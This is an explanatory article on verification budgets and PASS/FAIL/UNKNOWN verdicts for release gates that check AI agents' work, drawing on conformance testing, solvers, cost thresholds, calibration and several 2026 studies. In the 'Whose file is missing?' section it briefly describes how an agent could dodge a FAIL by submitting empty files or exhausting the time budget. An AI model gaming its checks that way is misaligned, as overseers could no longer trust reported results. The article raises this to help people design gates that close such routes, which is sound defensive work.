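# Verification budgets and the UNKNOWN verdict: how AI agents can withhold work they cannot confirm

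## What is a verification budget, and what do PASS, FAIL and UNKNOWN mean?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and calling other tools as it goes. When the agent presents a result, a person can check whether it is fit for use, but often the pipeline around the agent does this automatically, by running tests or using a second model as a judge. Checking uses tokens (the units of text by which providers meter a language model), model calls, machine time or money. The verification budget is the amount of these resources available for checking.

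A check can end without an answer because the test machine crashes, the tests turn out to be irrelevant, or the money runs out. A pipeline that allows only PASS and FAIL must still record one of them. If it also allows UNKNOWN, it can record that the check was inconclusive, then withhold the work or send it to someone better placed to judge.

### One bug, from report to release

Suppose a customer of an online shop reports that the checkout charges tax twice on any order that includes a gift voucher. A coding agent receives the report, a copy of the source code and one hour of machine time. It edits a function and proposes a patch. The patch is a candidate, meaning work that an agent proposes as finished, whether or not it is correct.

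The verifier is whatever judges the candidate, which could be a proof checker, a model or a person. In the shop it is a suite of 400 small tests, each of which runs part of the checkout code and compares the result with the expected one. A candidate must pass two acceptance checks before release. The bug check tests whether an order with a voucher is now taxed once, and the regression check tests whether everything the suite confirmed before the patch still works. Researchers use much the same pair of conditions to score coding agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. *AgentBetta* (Babu, 2026) counts a fix as a success only if the designated tests that failed on the old code now pass and the tests that validly passed before still do.

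Each check returns a verdict. PASS means that the check ran and found that the stated condition holds, and FAIL means that it ran and found that the condition does not hold. UNKNOWN means that the check established neither. A PASS covers only the stated condition, so a patch can pass the regression check and still contain a rounding error that none of the 400 tests checks for. Depending on the verdicts, the gate then releases the patch to the live shop or blocks it. The shop's gate is fail-closed, meaning that it releases a patch only if both checks return PASS. An UNKNOWN therefore blocks the patch, just as a FAIL does.

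The full suite takes twelve minutes to run, but nothing so far prevents the agent from spending fifty-nine minutes of its hour on editing. The shop could set aside fifteen minutes as a reserve, the part of the total budget that production may not use. The pipeline, rather than the agent, would control this limit. A reserve helps because checking comes last and otherwise gets only the time left over from earlier steps.

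### The verdict and what the pipeline does about it

UNKNOWN describes the evidence, while abstention is an action, either withholding a candidate or declining a task. They often occur together, but either can occur without the other. After an UNKNOWN, the shop might abstain, or it might run the check again or escalate, which means passing the undecided case to a stronger verifier or a person, such as a senior programmer. It might even release the patch if the change only corrects a spelling mistake in the page footer. An agent can also abstain when no check has run, for instance because it lacks permission to edit the tax code. The right action depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, but the verdict should not change with that harm, because the tests establish as much about a patch in the week before Christmas as in a quiet week in February.

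The opposite design is the forced decision, in which the verifier must answer PASS or FAIL regardless of its evidence. A pipeline might want a third verdict because a forced answer doesn't show whether the check was conclusive.

Suppose the agent handles 100 bug reports in a year. The gate records 70 PASS, 10 FAIL and 20 UNKNOWN verdicts, and the shop withholds all 20 UNKNOWN patches. Later inspection shows that 6 of the PASS patches were bad (false accepts) and 2 of the FAIL patches were good (false rejects). Coverage, the share of all cases that the system decides as PASS or FAIL, is 80%. (Programmers also use "coverage" for the share of code that a test suite exercises.) Selective accuracy, the share of decided cases that the system gets right, is 72 out of 80, or 90%. Customers receive only the 70 released patches, of which 64, or about 91%, are good.

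### Three runs that end in UNKNOWN

In the first run, the agent has written a patch, but the test server is down, so none of the tests the gate requires can run. A gate that checks only whether the test command ended cleanly will record a FAIL and may send the agent back to repair a good patch. Waiting ten minutes and rerunning the tests will probably show whether the patch works.

The second run is easier to misread. The server works and all 400 tests pass, but none of them places an order with a gift voucher. The regression check gets a PASS, while the bug check gets an UNKNOWN because no result in the run bears on double taxation. Running the suite again would waste the budget, however much of it remains. The pipeline needs a new test that fails on the old code and passes on a correct fix.

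In the third run, the shop has no reserve. The agent spends fifty-four minutes on editing, which leaves six for a suite that needs twelve, and time runs out after 200 of the 400 tests. None has failed, but the regression check returns UNKNOWN because a PASS requires all 400 to succeed. If test 137 had shown a real regression, the verdict would have been FAIL immediately, with 263 tests still to run, because one broken function is enough to refute the claim that everything still works.

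An UNKNOWN is much more useful when the verifier includes the reason, because the reason determines whether the remedy is to wait, write a test, or allow six more minutes.

### Where the third verdict comes from

Telecommunications engineers needed a third verdict besides pass and fail before today's AI agents, when they tested whether equipment from different makers followed the same protocol, the agreed rules by which machines exchange messages. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1994), the first part of the international standard ISO/IEC 9646, defines three verdicts for these conformance tests: pass, fail and inconclusive. Its first edition dates from 1991. The International Telecommunication Union's standards arm publishes a counterpart, Recommendation X.290, and ITU-T (1995) lists a version from November 1988.

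A fail can rest on an outcome that "demonstrates" nonconformance, while a pass only "gives evidence" of conformance. The wording differs because, as ISO/IEC explain in their introduction, testing can detect errors but not their absence. The verdict is inconclusive when the outcome permits neither a pass nor a fail. For example, a tester can't see how a device closes a connection if the device refuses to open one, which the protocol allows.

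That third verdict, inconclusive, is narrower than UNKNOWN. In ITU-T's *Recommendation X.290* (1995), a test case receives a verdict only when the events of the run match a sequence that the test case defines. An inconclusive result is therefore one that the test's author anticipated and marked as neither a pass nor a fail. When the events match no defined sequence, the laboratory gives no verdict and records either a "test case error" (the test itself was faulty) or an "abnormal termination" (the test system stopped early for another reason). The shop's dead server belongs in this no-verdict group. UNKNOWN covers both groups. Combining them is convenient for a gate, because neither justifies a release, but it is one more reason to record the cause alongside the verdict.

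ISO/IEC 9646 included a notation for writing tests, the Tree and Tabular Combined Notation, which has since become a programming language for tests, TTCN-3. *The Tree and Tabular Combined Notation version 3* (2001), a draft from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, still used the old name. ETSI's *The Testing and Test Control Notation version 3* (2021) defines five verdicts: pass, fail, inconc (inconclusive), none (the starting value) and error. Test writers can set the first four. Only the test system can set error, and no later result can overwrite it. A test case that exceeds its time limit receives error, not inconc, so TTCN-3 groups timeouts with malfunctions.

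Automated theorem proving also uses a third answer. An SMT solver is a program that takes a logical formula, possibly about integers or functions, and looks for values that make it true. *Basic Commands*, a guide to the solver Z3, gives the possible answers as sat (such values exist), unsat (none exist) and unknown (Z3 cannot determine which). An engineer can use a solver as a verifier by asking it for a counterexample, which in the shop example would be an order on which the patched function charges tax twice. An unsat answer then amounts to PASS, and a sat answer to FAIL, with the offending order attached. The index of a Haskell library for the solvers' common language, on Hackage, lists timeout, memout (the memory ran out) and incomplete as reasons for an unknown answer. Incomplete generally means that the solver's method cannot settle every formula of that type. Unlike in TTCN-3, running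 out of time counts as an ordinary unknown.

Solver benchmarks also show that "unknown" describes the state of the evidence rather than the thing under test. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) describes SMT-LIB as an international effort that maintains the solvers' common language and a large library of benchmark formulas. In June 2015 SMT-LIB announced a release that changed the status of many old benchmarks from "unknown" to "sat" or "unsat". Whether a formula is satisfiable does not change between releases, so the new statuses reflected what people had learned. *Selected Benchmarks*, a list for the 2007 solver competition SMT-COMP, notes that the organisers also changed some statuses after new evidence cast doubt on an earlier SAT or UNSAT.

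The corresponding idea in pattern recognition is the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to assign a class. A machine that reads postcodes, for example, can send a smudged digit to a human sorter instead of guessing between a 1 and a 7. The reject option is a rule for acting, closer to abstention and escalation than to a verdict, and it comes with a theory of when declining is better than guessing.

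Audits of ordinary software still use the three values. Case (2026), in *Operational Identity*, describes a procedure for checking whether a record system treats two records as the same thing when its own declared rules say that they are. The procedure assumes that certain conditions hold, including that every past change to the records is labeled accurately. If one of those conditions fails, the verdict is INDETERMINATE, because comparison with an unreliable baseline gives no information about the system. Case also proves that a PASS can stop holding when the auditor adds more history, even though neither the system nor the examined records have changed, so a PASS depends on the evidence examined, as an UNKNOWN does.

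### The same three values in an agent

AgentBetta, which Babu published in September 2026, is an agent that starts each task with a modest allowance of context, tools, permissions and computing resources, and expands it only when verification justifies doing so. Its verifier returns a verdict of PASS, FAIL or INDETERMINATE, along with a structured record of the evidence behind it. Where possible, the verifier uses executable tests and other deterministic checks. Otherwise, it can use a fixed outside evaluator, kept separate from the model that did the work so that the model does not approve its own output.

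A PASS ends the run, and only a PASS returns what the algorithm labels a "verified result". This is a fail-closed gate. After any other verdict, the controller examines the evidence and tries to identify which allowance was too small, then enlarges it and runs the task again. If it can't find a cause or a safe enlargement, it returns an unsuccessful or blocked result. If the run budget is gone, it returns a result marked as having exhausted its limit. FAIL and INDETERMINATE follow the same branch of the algorithm, so the INDETERMINATE label alone has little effect, and any difference in treatment has to come from the attached evidence.

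An agent can have a sensible set of verdicts and still be bad at its job. In a small trial on eight SWE-bench bugs with two attempts at each, AgentBetta succeeded in one of its 16 runs (6.25%), while SWE-agent, a system built for programming, succeeded in 75%.

Missing verdicts affected another of Babu's experiments, which compared AgentBetta with Reflexion, an agent design that uses feedback in words to improve over repeated trials. Each agent was meant to make three attempts at each of 40 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Of Reflexion's 120 attempts, 55 never received a score, compared with 5 of AgentBetta's. Some of Reflexion's unscored attempts had hit failures at the model provider, and in others the agent had used up the shared allowance of model calls before the judge finished scoring. Babu excluded the unscored attempts from the success rates instead of counting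 them as failures, and treats the comparison as exploratory.

How unscored attempts are counted can change which agent ranks higher. Among scored attempts, Reflexion succeeded on 38% and AgentBetta on 27%. If every unscored attempt counted as a failure, Reflexion would drop to 21% and AgentBetta to 26%. If every unscored attempt had been a success, Reflexion would be at 67%. The scores can't narrow that range, because the unscored runs ended before anyone had checked their answers.

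## What does a third verdict gain over a forced yes or no?

A third verdict helps when guessing would do more expected harm than declining to guess. C. K. Chow stated this comparison as a rule in 1970, in work on pattern recognition, the field the reject option comes from. The rule uses the probability that a candidate is good and the harm from each possible mistake to choose the action with the least expected harm.

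### Three costs and two thresholds

Suppose the online shop puts numbers on its mistakes. A false accept, which lets a bad patch reach customers, costs 10 units. A false reject throws away a good patch and costs 1. Abstaining means handing the patch to a senior programmer, whose time costs 0.5. Correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability that the patch is good, the expected costs are:

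- 10 × (1 − p) for accepting
- p for rejecting
- 0.5 for abstaining, whatever p is

The gate should abstain when accepting and rejecting both have an expected loss above 0.5. The expected loss is 10 × (1 − p) for accepting and p for rejecting, so the gate accepts when p is at least 0.95, rejects when p is at most 0.5, and abstains in between. A gate that must answer yes or no switches from rejecting to accepting where the two losses are equal, at p = 10/11, or about 0.91.

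| p | Accept | Reject | Abstain | Forced gate | Saving from a third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.50 | accepts, 0.30 | none |
| 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.50 | accepts, 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | rejects, 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 7.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | rejects, 0.30 | none |

At 0.92 the forced gate releases a patch that is a little too risky, and at 0.8 it discards one that is probably good. The expected loss happens to be the same in both cases, and abstaining would reduce it by 0.3 units.

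The forced gate does worst at p = 10/11, where accepting and rejecting both cost 10/11. If the programmer's time costs more than that, accepting or rejecting costs less than abstaining at every p. For a false-accept cost A and a false-reject cost R, abstaining can help only if the programmer's time costs less than A × R / (A + R), which is always below the smaller of the two costs. Raising the cost of a bad patch from 10 to 1,000 moves this limit only from 0.91 to just under 1, because a forced gate can always reject, at a cost of at most 1. A shop that already rejects whenever it is in doubt should expect a third verdict mainly to save good patches it now rejects, rather than to stop many more bad ones.

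The rule also works when the verifier doesn't output a probability. The shop's gate recorded 20 UNKNOWN verdicts in a year. If inspection shows that 16 of those patches were good, then p is about 0.8 for a patch with that verdict. Releasing all 20 would have cost 40 units, discarding them would have cost 16, and handing them to the programmer would have cost 10. If the verifier had separated good patches from bad so well that no patch fell between 0.5 and 0.95, the third option would have saved nothing.

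### Costs written as points

The yearly Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) builds the same comparison into its scoring. The competitors are programs that try to establish whether another program has a stated property, such as always terminating. Beyer and Strejček (2026) give the current rules in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*. A True answer (the property holds) gains 2 points if right and loses 32 if wrong. A False answer gains 1 or loses 16. Every other result scores zero. For the 2024 competition, Beyer's *Software Verification and Witness Validation* listed "unknown" at 0 points. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* counts a result as UNKNOWN when the tool cannot decide the problem, crashes, or runs out of time or memory.

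Under these scoring rules, if p is the probability that the property holds, answering True earns 2p − 32 × (1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 16/17, or about 0.94. At p = 0.8, for instance, answering True would lose 4.8 points on average. Answering False has a positive expected score only when the probability that the property fails exceeds 16/17. Between these two thresholds, the best expected score is zero. In some categories the thresholds are slightly higher, because a correct answer earns nothing unless the tool also supplies a witness, a machine-readable justification, and a second tool confirms it.

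Some tools finish below zero. CSeq scored −12,677 in one of the 2026 category groups for C programs and −48 in another, so a program that answered "unknown" for every task would have beaten it in both. Goblint scored 22,673 points over all C tasks, all from True answers, and still came within a fifth of CPAchecker's 27,979. A verifier that can in effect return only PASS or UNKNOWN may therefore still be strong.

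SV-COMP's penalties are set by convention rather than by measuring harm, so a team can't simply adopt them. But they do discourage guessing, whereas a benchmark that gives zero for both a wrong answer and a blank does not.

### Coverage against selective accuracy

Often nobody knows how much harm a mistake would do, but a developer can still vary the threshold and measure how coverage and selective accuracy change. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener analysed this trade-off for classifiers in 2010. Lowering the threshold raises coverage because the gate decides more cases, but the added cases are more doubtful, so selective accuracy tends to fall.

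Suppose a verifier has scored ten patches. The gate releases the highest-scoring ones, down to some cut-off, and abstains on the rest.

| Rank | Score | On inspection | Coverage if the cut-off is here | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | good | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.97 | good | 20% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.96 | good | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.92 | bad | 40% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.88 | good | 50% | 80% |
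| 6 | 0.81 | good | 60% | 83% |
| 7 | 0.74 | good | 70% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.63 | bad | 80% | 75% |
| 9 | 0.55 | good | 90% | 78% |
| 10 | 0.51 | bad | 100% | 70% |

The fall from 100% to 70% is uneven. Moving the cut-off from rank 4 to rank 7 improves both numbers, because three good patches follow the bad one.

Chow's rule picks one point on this list. Suppose releasing a bad patch costs 10 units, discarding a good one costs 1, and handing one to the programmer costs 0.5. The gate then releases ranks 1 to 3 and hands the other seven patches to the programmer, for a total of 3.5 units. A forced gate also releases the bad patch at rank 4 and discards four good patches among the last six, for a total of 14. Most of the difference comes from rank 4, but even if that patch had been good, the forced gate would have cost 4 units, which is still more than 3.5.

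Selective accuracy is easy to inflate when nobody reports coverage with it. A gate that released only the first patch would be right every time but leave nine-tenths of the work undone. Two gates can be compared on selective accuracy only if they have the same coverage or one is better on both measures.

Declining more often doesn't necessarily make the remaining decisions better, either. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave several language models the same 300 claims with the same prepared evidence and asked for a verdict on each. A model with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims, while a larger one from the same family, with 27 billion, was right on 156. The bigger models withheld a verdict on many more claims, but the verdicts they did give were correct no more often. This result calls for some caution, because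 "not enough information" was one of the permitted verdicts and was the correct one for some claims.

### Turning a judge's rating into a probability

Chow's rule leads to bad decisions if its input isn't a true probability. Suppose a model acting as judge rates patches at 0.95, but only 70% of the patches with that rating are good. The average loss from releasing one is 3 units, instead of the 0.5 calculated from the rating. Calibration corrects such ratings by comparing them with known outcomes.

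*Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026) describes GLEAN, a calibrated verifier for agents that diagnose patients by working through their hospital data and requesting examinations. A judge model checks whether each of the agent's steps agrees with a clinical guideline. GLEAN takes the probability s that the judge assigns to "yes" rather than "no" and converts it to log(s / (1 − s)), which is zero when s is 0.5, positive above that and negative below. It then adds these values over all steps, giving earlier steps less weight, to get a total S.

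S is still only a score. To turn it into a probability, GLEAN fits the curve p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wS + b))) to 100 past cases whose outcomes are known. The fitting method is Bayesian logistic regression, which averages the curve over many plausible values of w and b instead of trusting a single best pair. That is a sensible precaution with so few labels. (With several guidelines per step, S becomes a short list of numbers, but the method is the same.)

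In a test with a small model as both agent and judge, this last stage changed the probabilities substantially but barely affected the ranking. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed share of correct diagnoses, fell from 0.223 to 0.036. The chance that a randomly chosen correct diagnosis scored above a randomly chosen incorrect one rose only from 0.855 to 0.857. In the half of cases with the highest confidence, about 24% of the diagnoses were wrong both before and after calibration. Calibration therefore gave GLEAN a number that a gate can reasonably compare with a threshold such as 0.95, but it did not make GLEAN better at telling good diagnoses from bad ones.

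A calibrated probability also depends on how often the agent is right. Half of the diagnoses in GLEAN's test set were correct. Evidence that supports a probability of 0.8 there would support about 0.97 for an agent that is right 90% of the time, and 0.5 for one that is right 20% of the time. Under the shop's costs, the gate would accept in one setting and reject in the other on the same evidence. The 100 labelled cases therefore need to come from the kind of work the gate will check.

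### Setting the threshold from labelled cases

A team that trusts only the order of the scores can set the threshold directly from past patches of known quality. It picks the lowest cut-off score at which the share of good patches among those released meets its target. With a target of 85% and the ten patches above, the cut-off falls at rank 7. If patch 7 had been bad, the cut-off would have moved to rank 3, so ten cases are far too few to set the threshold reliably.

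Conformal methods replace this search with a counting argument that comes with a guarantee. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) applies a conformal method to question-answering systems. The system answers each question several times, say ten, and the procedure ranks the distinct answers by frequency. For every question in a labelled set, the procedure records the rank of the acceptable answer, which is 1 if the most frequent answer is right, 2 if the second most frequent is, and infinity if none of the answers is.

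With n labelled questions and a target of 1 − α, the procedure sorts the recorded ranks and uses the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. For 99 questions and a target of 95%, this is the 95th rank. If that rank is 2, the system returns its two most frequent answers to every new question, and at least one of them will be acceptable with a probability of at least 95%. This holds for good and bad systems alike, as long as the new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones. Its rank is then equally likely to land in any of 100 positions, and 95 of those fall within the threshold. If five or more of the 99 questions had no acceptable answer at all, the threshold is infinite and no list of the system's answers can meet the target, so a gate should abstain.

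Mouzouni also claims that the true probability exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1). This upper bound requires scores without ties, but ranks are whole numbers and often tie. The lower bound, which is the one that matters for safety, holds even with ties.

Both bounds assume exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the labelled and new cases together would not change their joint distribution. Mouzouni notes that this assumption can fail if someone hand-picked the labelled cases, the agent has changed since calibration, or an adversary chooses new questions after seeing the old ones. An agent that revises a patch until the gate accepts it probably breaks the assumption too, because the agent is then selecting patches by the gate's score.

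Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases, and accuracy among the released answers can be much lower. For example, a variant of the method might return longer lists for harder questions, with a gate that releases an answer only when the list contains exactly one. Over 100 questions, 95 lists may contain an acceptable answer, as guaranteed, while all five failures are among the 20 answers that the gate released. Selective accuracy would then be 75%. This is easy to miss because conformal methods use "coverage" for the 95%, not for the share of cases that the system decides.

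The guarantee also holds only on average over the possible sets of labels. Mouzouni proposes that a person check 50 to 100 of the system's top answers, and defines its "reliability level" as the number of correct answers divided by one more than the number checked. GPT-4.1, an older model, reached 94.6% on grade-school mathematics. With 50 checks, a system that is right 90% of the time could plausibly receive any level from about 80% to 96%, so a buyer who needs 95% might accept it by luck.

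### Who decides the withheld cases?

The programmer's 0.5 units cover only the time spent on a patch. Someone still has to decide and may decide wrongly, so one can object that abstaining only passes the work and the risk to someone else. Pavlíček and colleagues note that a fixed penalty for abstaining is a special case, in which the next decision maker's loss is constant. In general, the expected loss from abstaining is the loss from handling the case plus the expected loss from the next decision maker's mistakes. Abstaining is better only if this sum is lower than the expected loss from the better forced decision.

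A forced gate rejects the patch with p = 0.8, at an expected loss of 0.8 units. If a programmer reviewing it instead approves one bad patch in twenty and discards one good patch in twenty, those mistakes add 0.14 units to the 0.5 for time. The total of 0.64 is still below the forced gate's 0.8. If the programmer approved one bad patch in five, the total would rise to 0.94, and the shop would do better to reject the patch without review. If the programmer had no more information than the gate, review would lead to the same decision and add 0.5 units for time. If nobody reviews the withheld patches, the shop has in effect rejected them all.

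The objection therefore depends on what the fallback adds, which Pavlíček and colleagues measured in their fact-checking study. In their procedure, called a Tribunal, two model roles propose quotations from the evidence, a third audits them, and ordinary code derives a verdict or abstains. On its own, the Tribunal was right on 153 to 164 of the 300 claims, depending on which models filled the roles. The small judge was right on more, 186, because the Tribunal abstained on almost half of the claims. When the small judge's verdict was used wherever the Tribunal abstained, the combination was right on 195.

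The extra nine claims must all come from cases that the Tribunal decided, since the judge's verdict stayed in place on the others. Across the judges in the study, the replacements overturned 4 to 5% of correct verdicts but still raised each judge's overall accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points.

So the gain remained after the fallback here, but a simpler method did equally well at a similar cost. Asking the small judge five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict gave 196 correct answers. Before adding a stage that abstains, a developer should compare it with other uses of the same budget, including a further check of the doubtful cases.

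The shop would also need to measure how well its programmer judges withheld patches, which are likely to be harder than average. Someone who catches 95% of bad patches in ordinary review may catch far fewer among those that the tests could not settle. The price of 0.5 also assumes that the programmer has time to spare. At 80% coverage, 20 patches a year reach the programmer. At 30% coverage there would be 70, and each review would probably either cost more or get less time.

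## When should a check return UNKNOWN, and how do several checks combine?

*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate that reported PASS for about two weeks although some of its checks had never run. The gate protected a set of detectors, which search stored sensor readings for particular conditions. On the run Jeon recorded, the gate let the build through after 48 seconds, having run only six of the eight checks in its consistency section and neither of the two checks that test whether the detectors stay silent when they should.

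The pipeline waited for one database to be ready but not for another, which had not yet been set up when the checks tried to read it. A script caught the error, logged a warning and carried on. Every check that needed the missing data then correctly recorded "unavailable". The mistake came when the gate turned these records into a verdict.

### How missing results became a PASS

One of the gate's rules counted the violations among the checks that had produced a result and passed if there were none. It would therefore pass even if no check had produced a result.

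Another rule combined the results with a logical "and", which gives True only if every result is True. It blocked the release only if the outcome equalled False. With no results to combine, the code returned a placeholder meaning "no answer", which does not equal False, so this rule didn't block the release either. If only six of eight checks have results, the calculation leaves out the missing two.

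Both rules looked for violations among the checks that had run, but nothing compared the number of those checks with the number that should have run. The only visible sign was that the run finished quickly, because skipped checks take almost no time, and people are rarely suspicious of a fast build that passes.

The repair added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The gate now calculates the expected number of checks from their definitions and compares it with the number that ran. Unlike a hard-coded figure, the expected number rises automatically when a check is added. The "and" rule now passes only if the outcome is True, so the placeholder also blocks the release. These stricter rules apply in the shared pipeline but not on developers' own machines, where they may be working offline.

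The next build failed on the same six checks out of eight that had been passing for two weeks. It passed again only when all the expected checks ran. Jeon recommends testing every gate with an input for which no check runs, because an input on which everything works can't expose this fault.

Counting the checks does not ensure that they work. Later work on the same system found a detector that fired by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points. If it had stopped firing, the repaired gate would still have passed, because the gate's verdict did not depend on whether a detector found what it should.

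The case rests on Jeon's account alone, and readers can't inspect the system because Jeon anonymised it. Jeon examined only the two rules in the gate that decided the recorded run. *Silent Success* also describes eight related errors, but Jeon kept no count of the systems that turned out to be sound, so the collection can't show how common such errors are. Readers can easily confirm the fault without access to the system, because any rule that only counts violations will pass an empty list. Jeon's own tool for catching identifying details in the paper's files had the same fault.

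### Whose file is missing?

The repaired gate blocks a release whenever a check has no result, but somebody still has to supply that result. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) assigns that responsibility according to who owns the missing file. In its design, a worker (the agent) makes repeated attempts within a budget, and a gate that the worker can't modify checks each attempt. The gate returns PASS, REJECT or INCAPACITY. REJECT corresponds to FAIL and gives the worker another attempt if the budget allows. INCAPACITY, which is narrower than UNKNOWN, stops the run with an error.

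Suppose the worker has to deliver a file in JSON, a text format for structured data, and the gate can't read a JSON file it needs. If the file is the worker's output, the worker should be told about the error and try again. If it is the gate's own reference data, trying again is pointless because the worker isn't allowed to change that file. The gate can't distinguish these cases by inspecting the unreadable file, since its contents could be identical in both.

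The pipeline's author has already recorded the difference, though, by listing before the run which files the worker may not write. The list is meant to prevent tampering, but Bhardwaj and colleagues also use it to decide when a gate may return INCAPACITY. A gate may do so only if a file on the list is missing or unreadable, or if someone started the gate incorrectly. If the worker's file is missing, empty or garbled, the gate has to return a verdict on the work. In the online shop, a missing patch would be a FAIL and a missing test suite would be an UNKNOWN.

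Without this distinction, an agent that expected a FAIL could avoid it by delivering nothing. A fail-closed gate would release nothing either way, but the pipeline would call for a maintainer instead of asking the agent to try again. The task would also be left out of any error rate that covers only decided cases, so an agent trained or ranked on that rate would gain by submitting empty files for the hardest tasks.

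Bhardwaj and colleagues had a similar problem, though no agent was scheming. Twenty-four checkers in their catalogue returned the incapacity code for empty or malformed work. When a worker produced broken JSON, the run therefore ended, even though the gate had the error message the worker needed to retry. When the team tested its gates on 233 deliberately damaged pieces of work, 84 were marked "not judged" and left out of the statistics. Even if the gates had caught all the other 149, the share they missed could have been anything from 0 to 36%. The team later repaired the gates and measured their error rates again.

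The ownership rule keeps an empty delivery from counting as INCAPACITY, but it doesn't guarantee a REJECT. A check for forbidden commands will pass an empty file, so the gate must first require that the file exists and has content.

Time is harder to assign to an owner than a file is. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that exactly one of their three verdicts applies in every case, but the proof assumes that the check always finishes, so their engine lets a running gate finish even if it exceeds the time limit. The shop's gate cannot run past its limit, so unless some time is reserved for it, an agent could escape a FAIL by using up the hour.

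When no test places an order with a voucher, the verdict again depends on who is responsible for the test. If the task requires the agent to supply a test that reproduces the bug, a missing test is a FAIL. If the shop's testers maintain the suite, it is an UNKNOWN, and the testers have to write the test.

In Jeon's case, the uninitialised database belonged to the test environment, so the ownership rule would have stopped the run, just as Jeon's repair does. The repair works without identifying the cause, and its count catches a check that vanished without reporting anything. The ownership rule determines whether the agent or a maintainer has to act. The engine in *Bounded Loops* has a safeguard equivalent to Jeon's count, since no step counts as done without a gate verdict in a log that nobody can edit undetected.

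### One verdict from several checks

When a candidate must satisfy several conditions, the gate needs a rule for combining the verdicts. If every check is required, any FAIL gives FAIL. Otherwise any UNKNOWN gives UNKNOWN, and only if there is neither does the gate return PASS. For two checks, the full truth table is:

| | Other check: PASS | Other check: UNKNOWN | Other check: FAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
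| **One check: PASS** | PASS | UNKNOWN | FAIL |
| **One check: UNKNOWN** | UNKNOWN | UNKNOWN | FAIL |
| **One check: FAIL** | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL |

This is the "and" of Kleene's strong three-valued logic. You can derive an entry by replacing the UNKNOWN with PASS and then with FAIL. If another check has already failed, the combined verdict is FAIL both times, so the missing result makes no difference. If all the others have passed, the combined verdict depends on the undecided check, so it has to be UNKNOWN.

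Suppose the shop adds a speed check to its bug check and regression check, requiring an order to complete within two seconds. Four runs might end like this:

| Bug check | Regression check | Speed check | Combined | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | PASS | PASS | PASS | release the patch |
| PASS | PASS | UNKNOWN: another job slowed the server | UNKNOWN | measure the speed again |
| UNKNOWN: no test uses a voucher | FAIL: test 137 found a regression | PASS | FAIL | return the patch to the agent |
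| UNKNOWN: no test uses a voucher | UNKNOWN: time ran out | PASS | UNKNOWN | write a test and allow more time |

When test 137 fails, the shop can return the patch without first writing a voucher test. But it should log each check's verdict separately, because the bug check will still be UNKNOWN after the agent repairs the regression, and the combined FAIL doesn't show that.

The order of the checks affects how much work verification takes, but not the combined verdict. The gate can stop at the first FAIL, because nothing later can change the result. After an UNKNOWN, it is often worth continuing to checks that take little work, since a FAIL from one of them would make it unnecessary to resolve the UNKNOWN.

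Taken literally, the rule returns PASS if there are no verdicts, because an empty list contains neither a FAIL nor an UNKNOWN. This was the fault in Jeon's gate. A safe implementation starts with a fixed list of required checks, marks each one UNKNOWN, and overwrites an entry only when that check returns a verdict. A check that never runs then stays UNKNOWN and blocks the release without special code.

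Each additional check also adds another chance of an UNKNOWN. Suppose a gate requires ten checks, and each independently returns UNKNOWN on 5% of good patches. Even if no check fails a good patch, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of good patches will pass. The loss is much smaller if the UNKNOWNs share a cause. If they all result from the same server outage, the ten checks return UNKNOWN together, and about 95% of good patches still pass.

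The table can return UNKNOWN when the answer is already certain, because it treats each check separately. Suppose one required check passes only if the shop rounds half a penny up, and another passes only if it rounds half a penny down. Every patch must fail one of them, but while the server is down both checks return UNKNOWN, so the combined verdict is UNKNOWN too. A fail-closed gate blocks the patch either way, so the error does no harm there, except that it may waste money on reruns.

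The table also assumes that the checks test different conditions. If a proof checker and a test suite check the same condition, a PASS from the proof checker can establish it even if the tests return UNKNOWN. If one returns PASS and the other FAIL, at least one of them is wrong, and a truth table can't identify which.

### Which checks may return FAIL?

Because a single FAIL outweighs any number of PASS verdicts, one unreliable check can make a gate discard good work. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, restrict which checks have that power. FinVerify, published in November 2026, judges the numerical answers that agents extract or calculate from company reports. It has five groups of checks, called protocols:

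- whether the cited information was public at the relevant date
- whether the numbers appear in the cited source
- whether the figures share the same period, unit and scope
- whether the arithmetic and the accounting relations hold
- whether the agent used the right formula for the quantity in question

Fixed rules select the protocols that apply to an answer. The gate then follows the truth table and returns ACCEPT, REJECT or ABSTAIN. It also abstains if no protocol applies, so an empty list can't produce a PASS.

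A check may establish a violation only if it relies on an authoritative reference, such as a figure filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an official publication date or an established formula. A heuristic check, such as a trained model that estimates whether a passage supports a claim, can report a failure, but the gate records it as an abstention. In effect, the heuristic's FAIL becomes an UNKNOWN before the truth table applies.

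In one worked example, the task is to find Texas Instruments' total current assets for the 2025 financial year. The proposed answer is 8,946 million dollars, the correct sum of four numbers that appear in the filing, and three protocols find nothing wrong. But the company's filed formula for this total has five items, which add up to 13,750 million. The answer leaves out inventory, which is 4,804 million, so the accounting protocol returns FAIL and the gate rejects the answer.

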